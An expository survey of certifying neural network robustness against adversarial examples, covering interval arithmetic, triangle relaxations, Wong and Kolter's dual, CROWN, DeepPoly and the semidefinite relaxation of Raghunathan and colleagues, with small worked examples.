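# Certifying neural network robustness: fast linear relaxations and tight semidefinite bounds

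## The certification problem and what a relaxation does

Robustness certification means proving that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's answer. It is needed because attackers can make a network mislabel an input, usually a picture, with changes too slight for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed many defences, and attackers have kept breaking them. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recount that one defence lasted five days and that one group broke seven of the defences published at a single 2018 conference. A proof would rule out every attack that uses the kind of change it covers, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

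### Networks, perturbations and the margin

Most of this work concerns classifiers built from ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network alternates it with weighted sums. Starting from the input $x^{(0)}=x$, layer $k$ computes

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad x^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(k)}),$$

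where training has fixed the weights $W^{(k)}$ and the offsets $b^{(k)}$, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each entry is a neuron, and the value entering its ReLU is its pre-activation. The last layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class, $f(x)_1,\dots,f(x)_q$. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

A proof needs an exact meaning for "small change", and the literature mostly uses two. Around a clean input $\hat x$, the $\ell_\infty$ box and the $\ell_2$ ball are

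$$\mathcal B_\infty(\hat x,\epsilon)=\{x : |x_i-\hat x_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for all } i\}, \qquad \mathcal B_2(\hat x,\rho)=\{x : \|x-\hat x\|_2\le\rho\}.$$

In the box, each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The ball limits the straight-line distance from the centre, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the smallest box around a ball of radius $\rho$ has corners at distance $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, the corners are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A verifier that replaces the ball with the box has to verify all the extra inputs too.

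Neither set covers everything an attacker might do. Raghunathan and colleagues note that many successful attacks use changes that are plainly visible but inconspicuous, and these have no agreed mathematical model.

Let $i$ be the true class and $j$ a rival. The margin is the true class's score minus the rival's, and certification asks for its smallest value over the perturbation set $\mathcal X$:

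$$d_j=\min_{x\in\mathcal X}\; f(x)_i-f(x)_j .$$

The input is safe if $d_j>0$ for every rival $j$. With ten classes, checking this normally takes nine separate minimisations. Several papers, including one by Raghunathan and colleagues, instead maximise the rival's score minus the true class's score. This is the same problem with the sign reversed, so negating an upper bound from those papers gives a lower bound on the margin.

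### What an attack proves and what a bound proves

For an example small enough to check by hand, let the input be a single number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, let the two hidden neurons output $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let the margin be $1.5-h_1-h_2$. The two outputs are never both positive, so $h_1+h_2=|x|$. The worst-case margin is therefore $0.5$, at $x=\pm 1$, and the input is safe because this margin is positive.

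An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that the network gets wrong. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. If it reaches a negative margin, it has found such an input, which proves that the network is not robust on this set. Suppose instead that the search stops at $x=0.8$, with a margin of $0.7$. This shows only that the minimum margin is at most $0.7$, and the margin could still be negative at a point the search didn't reach.

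A lower bound comes at the minimum from the other side. Each hidden neuron in the example outputs something between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$. That is true but useless. The calculation allowed $h_1=h_2=1$, a combination that no real input produces. This is what a relaxation does: it replaces the network with an easier problem that allows every real behaviour and some impossible ones. Minimising over a larger set can only lower the answer, so

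$$\text{relaxed bound}\;\le\;\text{true worst-case margin}\;\le\;\text{margin found by an attack}.$$

A positive relaxed bound therefore certifies the input, because the true value cannot be lower than the bound. A negative bound is inconclusive, as in the toy example, where the input is safe but the relaxation is too loose to prove it. A tighter relaxation that confines each ReLU to a triangle gives exactly $0.5$ here and certifies the input.

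Papers usually report two numbers for a test set. Verified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a given perturbation size. The PGD upper bound is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the PGD attack at that size. The share of inputs that are actually safe lies between the two.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network against PGD attacks, then tested it on 1,000 random images with perturbations limited to a box with $\epsilon=0.1$. The PGD attack fooled the network on 9% of the images, so its robust accuracy is at most 91%. A linear relaxation certified none of the images, while their semidefinite relaxation certified 82%. With the linear result alone, the network's real robustness could be anywhere from 0% to 91%. The semidefinite result narrows that gap to nine points. The images in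 the gap may be safe ones that the relaxation could not certify or unsafe ones that the attack missed, and there are probably some of each. After the attack, the margin averaged 4.5 on the certified images and only 1.2 on the uncertified ones, which suggests that a stronger attack might break a few more.

### Why exact answers are expensive

All the verifiers discussed so far are sound, meaning that they never certify an unsafe input. They differ in whether they are complete, meaning that they reach a decision on every input given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return no decision for a safe input. Any method that solves a single relaxation and stops is incomplete.

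The cost of completeness comes from neurons that could be either on or off. To find them, a verifier first computes pre-activation bounds, which are proven lower and upper limits on the value entering each ReLU. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. For a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and offset $b$, over the $\ell_\infty$ box, the limits are

$$w^\top\hat x+b\;\pm\;\epsilon\,\|w\|_1,$$

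where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Take weights $(2,-1)$, no offset and a clean input $(0.5,\,0.2)$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ the pre-activation lies between $0.5$ and $1.1$, and the neuron is on for every allowed input. With $\epsilon=0.3$ the range is $-0.1$ to $1.7$, and it may be on or off. Later layers repeat the arithmetic with the intervals from the layer before, and the ranges tend to widen as they go.

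A neuron is stable if its bounds rule out a change of sign. Its ReLU then either leaves its input unchanged, if the neuron is always on, or outputs zero, if it is always off. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) use this in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* to remove stable neurons from the problem before solving it. The standard linear relaxation is exact for stable neurons, as Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, so all the looseness comes from the unstable neurons, whose bounds include both signs.

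A verifier can handle an unstable neuron exactly by treating its two cases separately. In the toy network, one case has $x\ge0$ and the other $x\le0$. The margin is at least $0.5$ in both, which completes the proof. However, the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an early complete verifier, *Reluplex*, and ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Naive splitting could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex split only when it had to, could ignore many of the ReLUs, and proved several useful properties. It can still take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

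Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their published proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. In their account, the short proof of a violation is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The whole problem is therefore polynomial for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

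Other restrictions help much less. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) showed that it stays NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide.

Strictly, these results concern whether a violation exists. The opposite question, whether an input is safe, is in co-NP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves this for the $\ell_\infty$ box. The proof does not carry over to the $\ell_2$ ball, where the distance limit is not linear, and the paper shows that the problem there is at least as hard.

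None of this proves that exact verification needs exponential time. An argument that it does would have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. These problems ask whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The hardness proofs for ReLU networks use the standard version, 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$ with $c>0$, though it is still not polynomial. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for exact verification or proved that none exists.

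### Convex relaxations and duality

Practical verifiers therefore relax the problem, nearly always to a convex one. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU is not convex, because it contains $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ but not their midpoint $(0,\,0.5)$. Enlarging such a set until it is convex adds points that were not in the original set, but it removes the risk that a solver will get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

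The simplest convex problem used here is a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. For example, the minimum of $x+y$ subject to $x\ge0$, $y\ge0$ and $x+2y\ge2$ is 1, at $x=0$, $y=1$.

A semidefinite program (SDP) also has a linear objective and linear constraints, but its unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix that must be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\a&1\end{pmatrix}$ is positive semidefinite exactly when $-1\le a\le1$. This condition constrains the entries jointly, and the semidefinite relaxation of a network uses it to relate the products of neuron values to one another.

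Duality turns the search for a minimum into a search for a lower bound. In the linear program above, multiply the constraint $x+2y\ge2$ by $\tfrac14$. Since $x$ and $y$ are not negative,

$$x+y\;\ge\;\tfrac14(x+2y)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

The multiplier $\tfrac14$ is feasible for the dual problem and gives a lower bound of $\tfrac12$ on the minimum. The best multiplier, $\tfrac12$, gives a bound of 1, which is the exact minimum. Because any feasible multiplier gives a valid bound, a verifier can improve the multipliers step by step and stop as soon as the bound on the margin rises above zero, without fully solving the relaxation. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) does this for semidefinite programs.

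### Networks not trained for the verifier

How much a relaxation can prove depends heavily on how the network was trained. One can train a network so that a particular relaxation is tight on it, and fast bounds can then prove a lot. An independently trained network is one whose training took no account of the verifier used to check it. Raghunathan and colleagues call such networks "foreign", and Dathathri and colleagues call them "verification-agnostic". The MNIST network on which the linear relaxation certified nothing was one of these. Training also affects how fast complete verifiers run. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports that an exact method based on integer programming ran fast on networks trained with a linear relaxation and much more slowly on normally trained ones.

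Dathathri and colleagues give three reasons why it is not always possible or wise to train a network to suit its verifier. Some training methods produce networks that withstand attacks but are hard to verify, and requiring every network to suit the verifier would exclude them. Production systems often have specialised training pipelines that are hard to change. Sometimes the specification is itself a neural network. For example, to check whether a classifier withstands changes in lighting, researchers may use a generative model that has learned what such changes look like. The verifier must then analyse that model too, even if the classifier was trained to be verifiable.

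For these networks, linear bounds scale to very large models but can be too loose to prove anything. Semidefinite bounds are usually much tighter, but Chiu and colleagues estimate that they become impractical to compute beyond about ten thousand neurons.

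## Linear relaxations and bound propagation, 2017–2018

A linear method replaces each ReLU in the network with a few linear inequalities, so finding the worst-case margin becomes a linear program. In 2017 and 2018, several groups worked out which inequalities fit a single ReLU most closely, and then how to bound the program's optimal value without solving it.

### The triangle around one ReLU

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $h=\max(z,0)$, and suppose the verifier has already proved that $l\le z\le u$, where $l<0<u$. Over this interval the graph of the ReLU is a flat segment from $(l,0)$ to $(0,0)$, followed by a rising one from $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The smallest convex region that contains both segments is the triangle with these three points as its corners. Two of its sides are the segments themselves, which give the inequalities $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$. The third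 side joins $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. It climbs by $u$ over a horizontal distance of $u-l$, so its slope is $u/(u-l)$, and the output must lie on or below it:

$$h\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed these three inequalities, which together form the triangle relaxation. The error they allow is largest at $z=0$, where the true output is 0 but the upper bound is $-ul/(u-l)$. This maximum error is 1 for a neuron with range $-2$ to $2$, and about $0.09$ for the unstable neuron in the previous section, whose range is $-0.1$ to $1.7$. The relaxation therefore adds little error for neurons that are only just unstable, and the most for those with wide ranges centred near zero.

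The upper line needs values for $l$ and $u$. Ehlers took initial values from interval arithmetic and built a linear program for the whole network. He then minimised and maximised each neuron's value under that program. This gave narrower ranges and therefore narrower triangles, and the process could be repeated. Ehlers narrowed the ranges further by adding the condition that the property under test fails, since a verifier only has to consider possible counterexamples. The relaxation was one part of a complete verifier, in which a logic solver fixed some neurons as on or off and the linear program tested whether any point was still consistent with those choices.

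Solving two linear programs per neuron, each with a variable for every neuron in the earlier layers, becomes impractical as networks grow. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* notes that a practical network may require millions of these programs.

### A two-neuron example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows what the triangle gains over interval arithmetic, and what it still misses. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let

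$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\quad z_2=x_1-x_2,\quad h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\quad \text{margin}=2.5-h_1-h_2 .$$

If both neurons are on, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is on, its output is $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, again at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore $0.5$, attained everywhere on the edge $x_1=1$. This is positive, so the input is safe.

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. In a larger network, if the outputs of one layer have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, the next layer's pre-activations lie within

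$$Wm+b\;\pm\;|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. This costs about as much as running the network twice. In the example it puts both pre-activations between $-2$ and $2$ and both outputs between 0 and 2, so the margin is at least $2.5-2-2=-1.5$.

With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the upper line of each triangle is $h\le\tfrac12z+1$. Adding the two lines gives

$$h_1+h_2\;\le\;\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3,$$

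and the margin is at least $-0.5$. The linear program cannot do better, because the point $x=(1,0)$ with $h_1=h_2=1.5$ satisfies all its constraints and has exactly this margin. The triangle has removed half of the interval method's error of 2, but the bound is still negative, so it fails to certify a safe input.

At $x=(1,0)$ the real network outputs $h_1=h_2=1$. The program raises both to $1.5$ by placing both neurons on their upper lines, which no real input can do. A ReLU touches its upper line only at the ends of its range, where $z$ is $-2$ or $2$. The first neuron reaches those ends only at the corners $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the second only at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Each triangle is already the tightest convex region around one ReLU, so the error comes from treating the two ReLUs separately, which allows pairs of outputs that no input can produce.

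### Wong and Kolter's dual

Adding the two upper lines proved the bound of $-0.5$ without a solver, by the dual argument from the previous section. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) showed how to choose the multipliers for a ReLU network of any depth in one backward pass.

The linear program has one multiplier per constraint, so each unstable neuron has three, one for the upper line and one for each of the lower sides $h\ge0$ and $h\ge z$. At the optimum, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. A point strictly between the ends of the range cannot lie on both the upper line and a lower side, so either the upper multiplier is zero or both lower ones are. The sign of a number passed down from the layer above determines which. The only remaining choice is a number $\alpha$ between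 0 and 1 that divides the weight between the two lower sides.

Let the network have $L$ layers of weights, and let $c$ be the vector with $1$ for the true class, $-1$ for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The pass starts from $\nu^{(L)}=-c$. For each hidden layer $k$, from the last to the first, it computes $\hat\nu^{(k)}=(W^{(k+1)})^\top\nu^{(k+1)}$ and then, for each neuron $r$,

$$\nu^{(k)}_r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the neuron is always off,}\\ \hat\nu^{(k)}_r & \text{if it is always on,}\\ \dfrac{u_r}{u_r-l_r}\,\hat\nu^{(k)}_r & \text{if it is unstable and }\hat\nu^{(k)}_r\ge0,\\ \alpha_r\,\hat\nu^{(k)}_r & \text{if it is unstable and }\hat\nu^{(k)}_r<0.\end{cases}$$

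A last multiplication by the first layer's weights gives $\hat\nu^{(0)}$. The margin over the $\ell_\infty$ box is then at least

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{L}(\nu^{(k)})^\top b^{(k)}\;-\;\hat x^\top\hat\nu^{(0)}\;-\;\epsilon\,\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_1\;+\sum_{\text{unstable }r} l_r\max(\nu_r,0).$$

The first two terms come from the offsets and the clean input. The third is the largest decrease that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can cause in a linear function. The last accounts for the unstable neurons and is never positive, because every $l_r$ in it is negative. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the third term becomes $\rho\,\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_2$ and the other terms do not change.

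In the two-neuron example, $\hat x=0$ and $\epsilon=1$. The pass gives $\hat\nu^{(1)}=(1,1)$, then $\nu^{(1)}=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, then $\hat\nu^{(0)}=(1,0)$. The bound is $2.5-0-1-2=-0.5$, which equals the exact optimum of the linear program. The two unstable neurons together lower the bound by 2.

This pass is almost identical to backpropagation, the calculation that finds gradients during training. It differs at the unstable neurons, where backpropagation would multiply by 0 or 1. Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter set $\alpha$ to $u/(u-l)$, the slope of the upper line, so that the multiplication no longer depends on the sign of $\hat\nu$ and the whole pass is linear.

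The same formula gives the pre-activation bounds. Each neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the previous layer, so the verifier can bound it from below as it does the margin, and from above by reversing the sign. Wong and Kolter do this layer by layer. They compute the first hidden layer's ranges exactly from the weights and $\epsilon$, use that layer's triangles to bound the second, and continue this way up to the output.

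### CROWN and backward substitution

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, reached nearly the same calculation without duality. Their method, CROWN, keeps one upper line and one lower line for each neuron. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is $h\ge\alpha z$, with a slope $\alpha$ that may be anything from 0 to 1. CROWN then works backward from the margin:

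1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. The coefficients are the true class's output weights minus the rival's.
2. Replace each output by one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, a small output gives a small margin, so use the lower line. If its coefficient is negative, use the upper line.
3. Replace each pre-activation by the weighted sum that produces it, and collect terms. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs that never exceeds the true margin.
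4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input is left. If the final function is $q^\top x+d$, its minimum over the box is $q^\top\hat x+d-\epsilon\|q\|_1$.

In the example both coefficients are $-1$, so both neurons get their upper lines:

$$2.5-h_1-h_2\;\ge\;2.5-\left(\tfrac12z_1+1\right)-\left(\tfrac12z_2+1\right)\;=\;0.5-\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)\;=\;0.5-x_1\;\ge\;-0.5 .$$

The input $x_2$ raises one pre-activation and lowers the other, so it cancels in the sum. Interval arithmetic loses this cancellation because it replaces each neuron with a range before taking the sum. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend bounding the margin as a single function instead of bounding the two class scores separately and subtracting.

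The lower slope had no effect here, because neither coefficient was positive. When it does matter, CROWN picks the line that leaves the least area between itself and the ReLU. That area is

$$\tfrac12\left(\alpha\,l^2+(1-\alpha)\,u^2\right),$$

which is linear in $\alpha$, so the minimum is always at one end. CROWN uses $\alpha=1$ when $u\ge|l|$ and $\alpha=0$ otherwise. Fast-Lin, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one, as Wong and Kolter did.

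The area rule is a heuristic and can choose badly. Keep the same two neurons and change the margin to $2.5+h_1-h_2$, whose true minimum is $0.5$ at $x=(1,-1)$. For the first neuron $u=|l|=2$, so CROWN's rule sets $\alpha=1$ and gives

$$2.5+(x_1+x_2)-\left(\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1\right)\;=\;1.5+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac32x_2\;\ge\;-0.5 .$$

With Fast-Lin's slope of $\tfrac12$, the function becomes $1.5+x_2$ and the bound is $0.5$, which is exact. Even interval arithmetic gives $0.5$, because its lower bound on $h_1$ is 0, while the line $h_1\ge z_1$ goes down to $-2$. The best slope depends on the margin, but the area rule uses only the neuron's range. A later method, α-CROWN, therefore optimises the slopes for each margin.

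On average the rule still helped. Zhang and colleagues used a binary search to find the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could certify, repeating the whole calculation for each $\epsilon$ they tried. On an MNIST network with four layers of up to 1,024 neurons, the average over 100 images rose by 21%, from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it rose by 26%, from 0.0013 to 0.0017. CROWN took about twice as long in both cases.

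CROWN also covers activation functions other than the ReLU. The sigmoid and tanh functions curve upward to the left of zero and downward to the right. If a neuron's input range lies on one side of zero, the line between the curve's endpoints gives one bound and a tangent gives the other. If the range spans zero, CROWN finds suitable tangents by binary search. These functions took about 20% more time to handle than ReLUs.

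### DeepPoly and a second dual

Other groups independently developed closely related methods. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. The method comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving that computer programs behave correctly. It gives every neuron an upper and a lower bound that are linear in earlier neurons (*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, 2020), and substitutes backward in the same way as CROWN. Singh, Gehr and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to image rotations by splitting the problem into parts.

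*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* describes how these methods are related. Fast-Lin and DeepZ, an earlier system from the DeepPoly group, keep the two lines parallel. CROWN and DeepPoly let the slopes differ, which gives better results. Wong and Kolter's backward pass becomes Fast-Lin if $\alpha=u/(u-l)$, and CROWN if $\alpha$ is chosen by CROWN's rule.

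Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, took a different route and applied duality to the original problem, with the exact ReLUs still in it. They attach multipliers to the network's own equations. With the sign converted to the margin, their bound is the minimum of

$$\text{margin}+\sum_k(\mu^{(k)})^\top\left(z^{(k)}-W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)}-b^{(k)}\right)+\sum_k(\lambda^{(k)})^\top\left(x^{(k)}-\mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(k)})\right),$$

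where each value may vary freely within its proven range. For any real input both brackets are zero and the expression equals the margin, so its minimum over the larger set cannot exceed the true worst case. This holds for any $\mu$ and $\lambda$. Once the multipliers are fixed, no term links one neuron's value to another's, and the minimum splits into many one-variable problems that have simple formulas. A verifier can then improve the multipliers by a gradient method.

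Dvijotham and colleagues proved that keeping the exact ReLU gives no tighter bound than the triangle, because the best multipliers for ReLU networks reach exactly the value of Ehlers's linear program. The method's advantage is that it accepts any activation function and can handle constraints such as a limit on the number of pixels an attacker changes. The search for multipliers is also a convex problem, whereas optimising $\alpha$ in Wong and Kolter's pass is not.

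### What the calculation costs

Once the pre-activation bounds are known, one backward pass bounds the margin and takes about as much computation as running the network once. Most of the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds, since every hidden neuron needs its own pass. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, bounding one layer means multiplying $n\times n$ matrices through all the layers before it, which takes time of order $mn^3$. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a total of order $m^2n^3$. Doubling the width makes the calculation take eight times as long. This growth is steep, but much slower than the exponential growth of exact methods.

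Wong and Kolter called this step the worst-scaling part of their method. In their version, the verifier sends one vector through the network for every input dimension and one for every unstable neuron. They judged this completely infeasible for ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs.

All of these passes are faster than a general solver because they consist of matrix multiplications, which GPUs are built to do. A solver has to handle every neuron's constraints together over many iterations. In bound propagation, the neurons of a layer become the rows of one matrix, and a verifier can stack the matrices for many images into a batch. On small networks, Zhang and colleagues found that solving the linear programs exactly took orders of magnitude longer than running CROWN.

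BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, reduces the work by running interval arithmetic first and skipping the backward pass for any neuron that the intervals already prove stable. In convolutional networks, each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so most coefficients are zero and a verifier need not store them. The backward pass loses some of this saving. A convolution applies the same weights at every position of the image, so a program can store them once. But the lines that replace the ReLUs have a different slope at each position, so after the first ReLU step every position needs its own coefficients. For a layer of $32\times32$ positions, that means 1,024 times as many numbers. The windows also widen, because two successive convolutions of width three produce a window of width five.

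In 2018 CROWN handled networks of just over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, took an average of 133 seconds on a network of 88,500 hidden neurons. Ordinary processors were too slow for larger networks. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly needed 29 to 41 hours for one image on large residual networks, which are deep networks with shortcut connections between layers. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs, took 34.5 milliseconds on a residual network of almost a million neurons, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020). It is this fast partly because it stops early.

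In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020) extended CROWN to any network that can be written as a graph of operations, including Transformers. They released the extended method as the library auto_LiRPA, which made it easier to apply to new kinds of network.

The largest networks analyzed so far are in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Its system, Scepter, works out the pattern of zero and repeated coefficients once, then generates a program that only has to do the arithmetic. The program can be reused for other weights and images because the pattern usually depends only on the network's architecture. On one A100 GPU, Scepter ran DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any other DeepPoly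 program in the comparison could handle had about 968,000 neurons. On networks that both could handle, Scepter was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA.

In eight years, the feasible size grew about a thousandfold, where "feasible" means only that the calculation finished. Scepter is faster than the older programs but computes the same bounds, so a bound that was too loose to certify an image is still too loose.

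### How errors grow with depth

In the two-neuron example, the relaxation reduced the margin by 1 with a single hidden layer. More layers make such losses worse, because each layer's triangles depend on ranges that earlier triangles have already widened.

Add a neuron to the example, in a second hidden layer, that computes $h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-2.5)$. In the real network $h_1+h_2$ never exceeds 2, so the pre-activation lies between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$ and the neuron is always off. The triangle relaxation allows $h_1+h_2$ to reach 3, which puts the upper limit at $0.5$. The verifier must now treat the neuron as unstable and give it a triangle of its own, with the upper line

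$$h_3\;\le\;\tfrac16\left(h_1+h_2\right).$$

The new triangle permits $h_3=0.5$ at the impossible point $h_1=h_2=1.5$. It also permits false values where the earlier layers are exact: at the real input $x=(1,0)$, where $h_1=h_2=1$, it allows any $h_3$ up to $\tfrac13$, although the true output is 0. If the next layer multiplies $h_3$ by 10, this error can lower the computed margin by as much as 5, even though the third neuron never switches on.

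*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* lists this recursion as one of the main sources of looseness, likely to be a particular problem in very deep networks and in recurrent ones, which apply the same layer repeatedly. The recursion loosens interval bounds far more than triangle bounds. Wong and Kolter compared the two on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each and $\epsilon=0.05$. The first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, and the triangle relaxation followed the true set of outputs closely. Interval arithmetic bounded the same output between $-11.68$ and $13.47$, a range about 600 times too wide. As $\epsilon$ rose to 0.1 and then 0.25, more neurons became unstable and the triangle relaxation also loosened substantially.

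Independently trained networks also fare worst because of their unstable neurons, which ordinary training does nothing to reduce. PGD training doesn't require neurons to be stable either, only that the network resist particular attacks. Each unstable neuron with positive $\nu$ lowers Wong and Kolter's bound, so training a network to raise the bound tends to remove these neurons. After such training, their MNIST network had few unstable neurons in any layer, and the backward pass came very close to the exact answer of the linear program. The gap between the two was much larger on random and normally trained networks, so the fixed choice of $\alpha$ loosens their bounds further, beyond what the triangles already lose.

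Wong and Kolter's results on normally trained networks show the effect on verified accuracy. Their MNIST classifier had three hidden layers and misclassified 1.07% of clean test images. With $\epsilon=0.1$, its verified accuracy was zero and the PGD upper bound was 18.3%. Most of the images were therefore truly unsafe, and the looseness of the relaxation can explain the failure to certify at most 18.3% of them. On average, the relaxation could certify correctly classified images only up to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.007. Normally trained networks of the same design for pictures of clothing and of house numbers also had zero verified accuracy, with PGD upper bounds of 18.2% and 16.6%.

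The bound certified robustness for only one normally trained network, which had a single hidden layer. This network recognised human activities from sensor data, and at $\epsilon=0.05$ its verified accuracy was 18.4%, with a PGD upper bound of 36.2%. The result is consistent with the errors compounding with depth, although the data and the perturbation size also differed.

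## The semidefinite relaxation, 2018

The triangle relaxation fails on the two-neuron example because it restricts each neuron's output separately. A semidefinite program has a variable for the product of every pair of values in the network, so it can restrict two neurons' outputs together. In 2018, three researchers published two papers that used this approach to certify robustness. The first paper's method covers only networks with one hidden layer and can prove little about networks that were not trained for it. The second paper's method handles any number of layers and works much better on networks trained independently of it.

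### A first certificate, for one hidden layer

In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) started from the gradient of the margin. If the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to at most $G$ everywhere in the box, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon G$.

With one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the margin is $v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ plus a constant, where $v$ holds the true class's output weights minus the rival's. Its gradient is $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_r$ is 1 if neuron $r$ is on and 0 if it is off. To bound this, the method lets every $s_r$ take any value from 0 to 1, even if no input produces that combination. It also uses the fact that the absolute entries of a vector $g$ add up to the largest value of $t^\top g$ over all $t$ with entries between $-1$ and $1$.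 With $s$ and $t$ limited to these ranges, the margin satisfies

$$\text{margin}(x)\;\ge\;\text{margin}(\hat x)\;-\;\epsilon\,\max_{s,\,t}\;\sum_{r,j} v_r\,s_r\,W_{rj}\,t_j .$$

The maximum is hard to compute because the expression being maximized contains products of unknowns. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that a semidefinite relaxation approximates MAXCUT well, and the certificate uses their construction. It rescales $s$ to run from $-1$ to $1$, puts 1, $t$ and $s$ into a vector $y$, and replaces each product $y_iy_j$ with an entry of a matrix $P$. A matrix of such products is positive semidefinite, and here its diagonal entries are at most 1. The relaxation allows every matrix that meets these two conditions.

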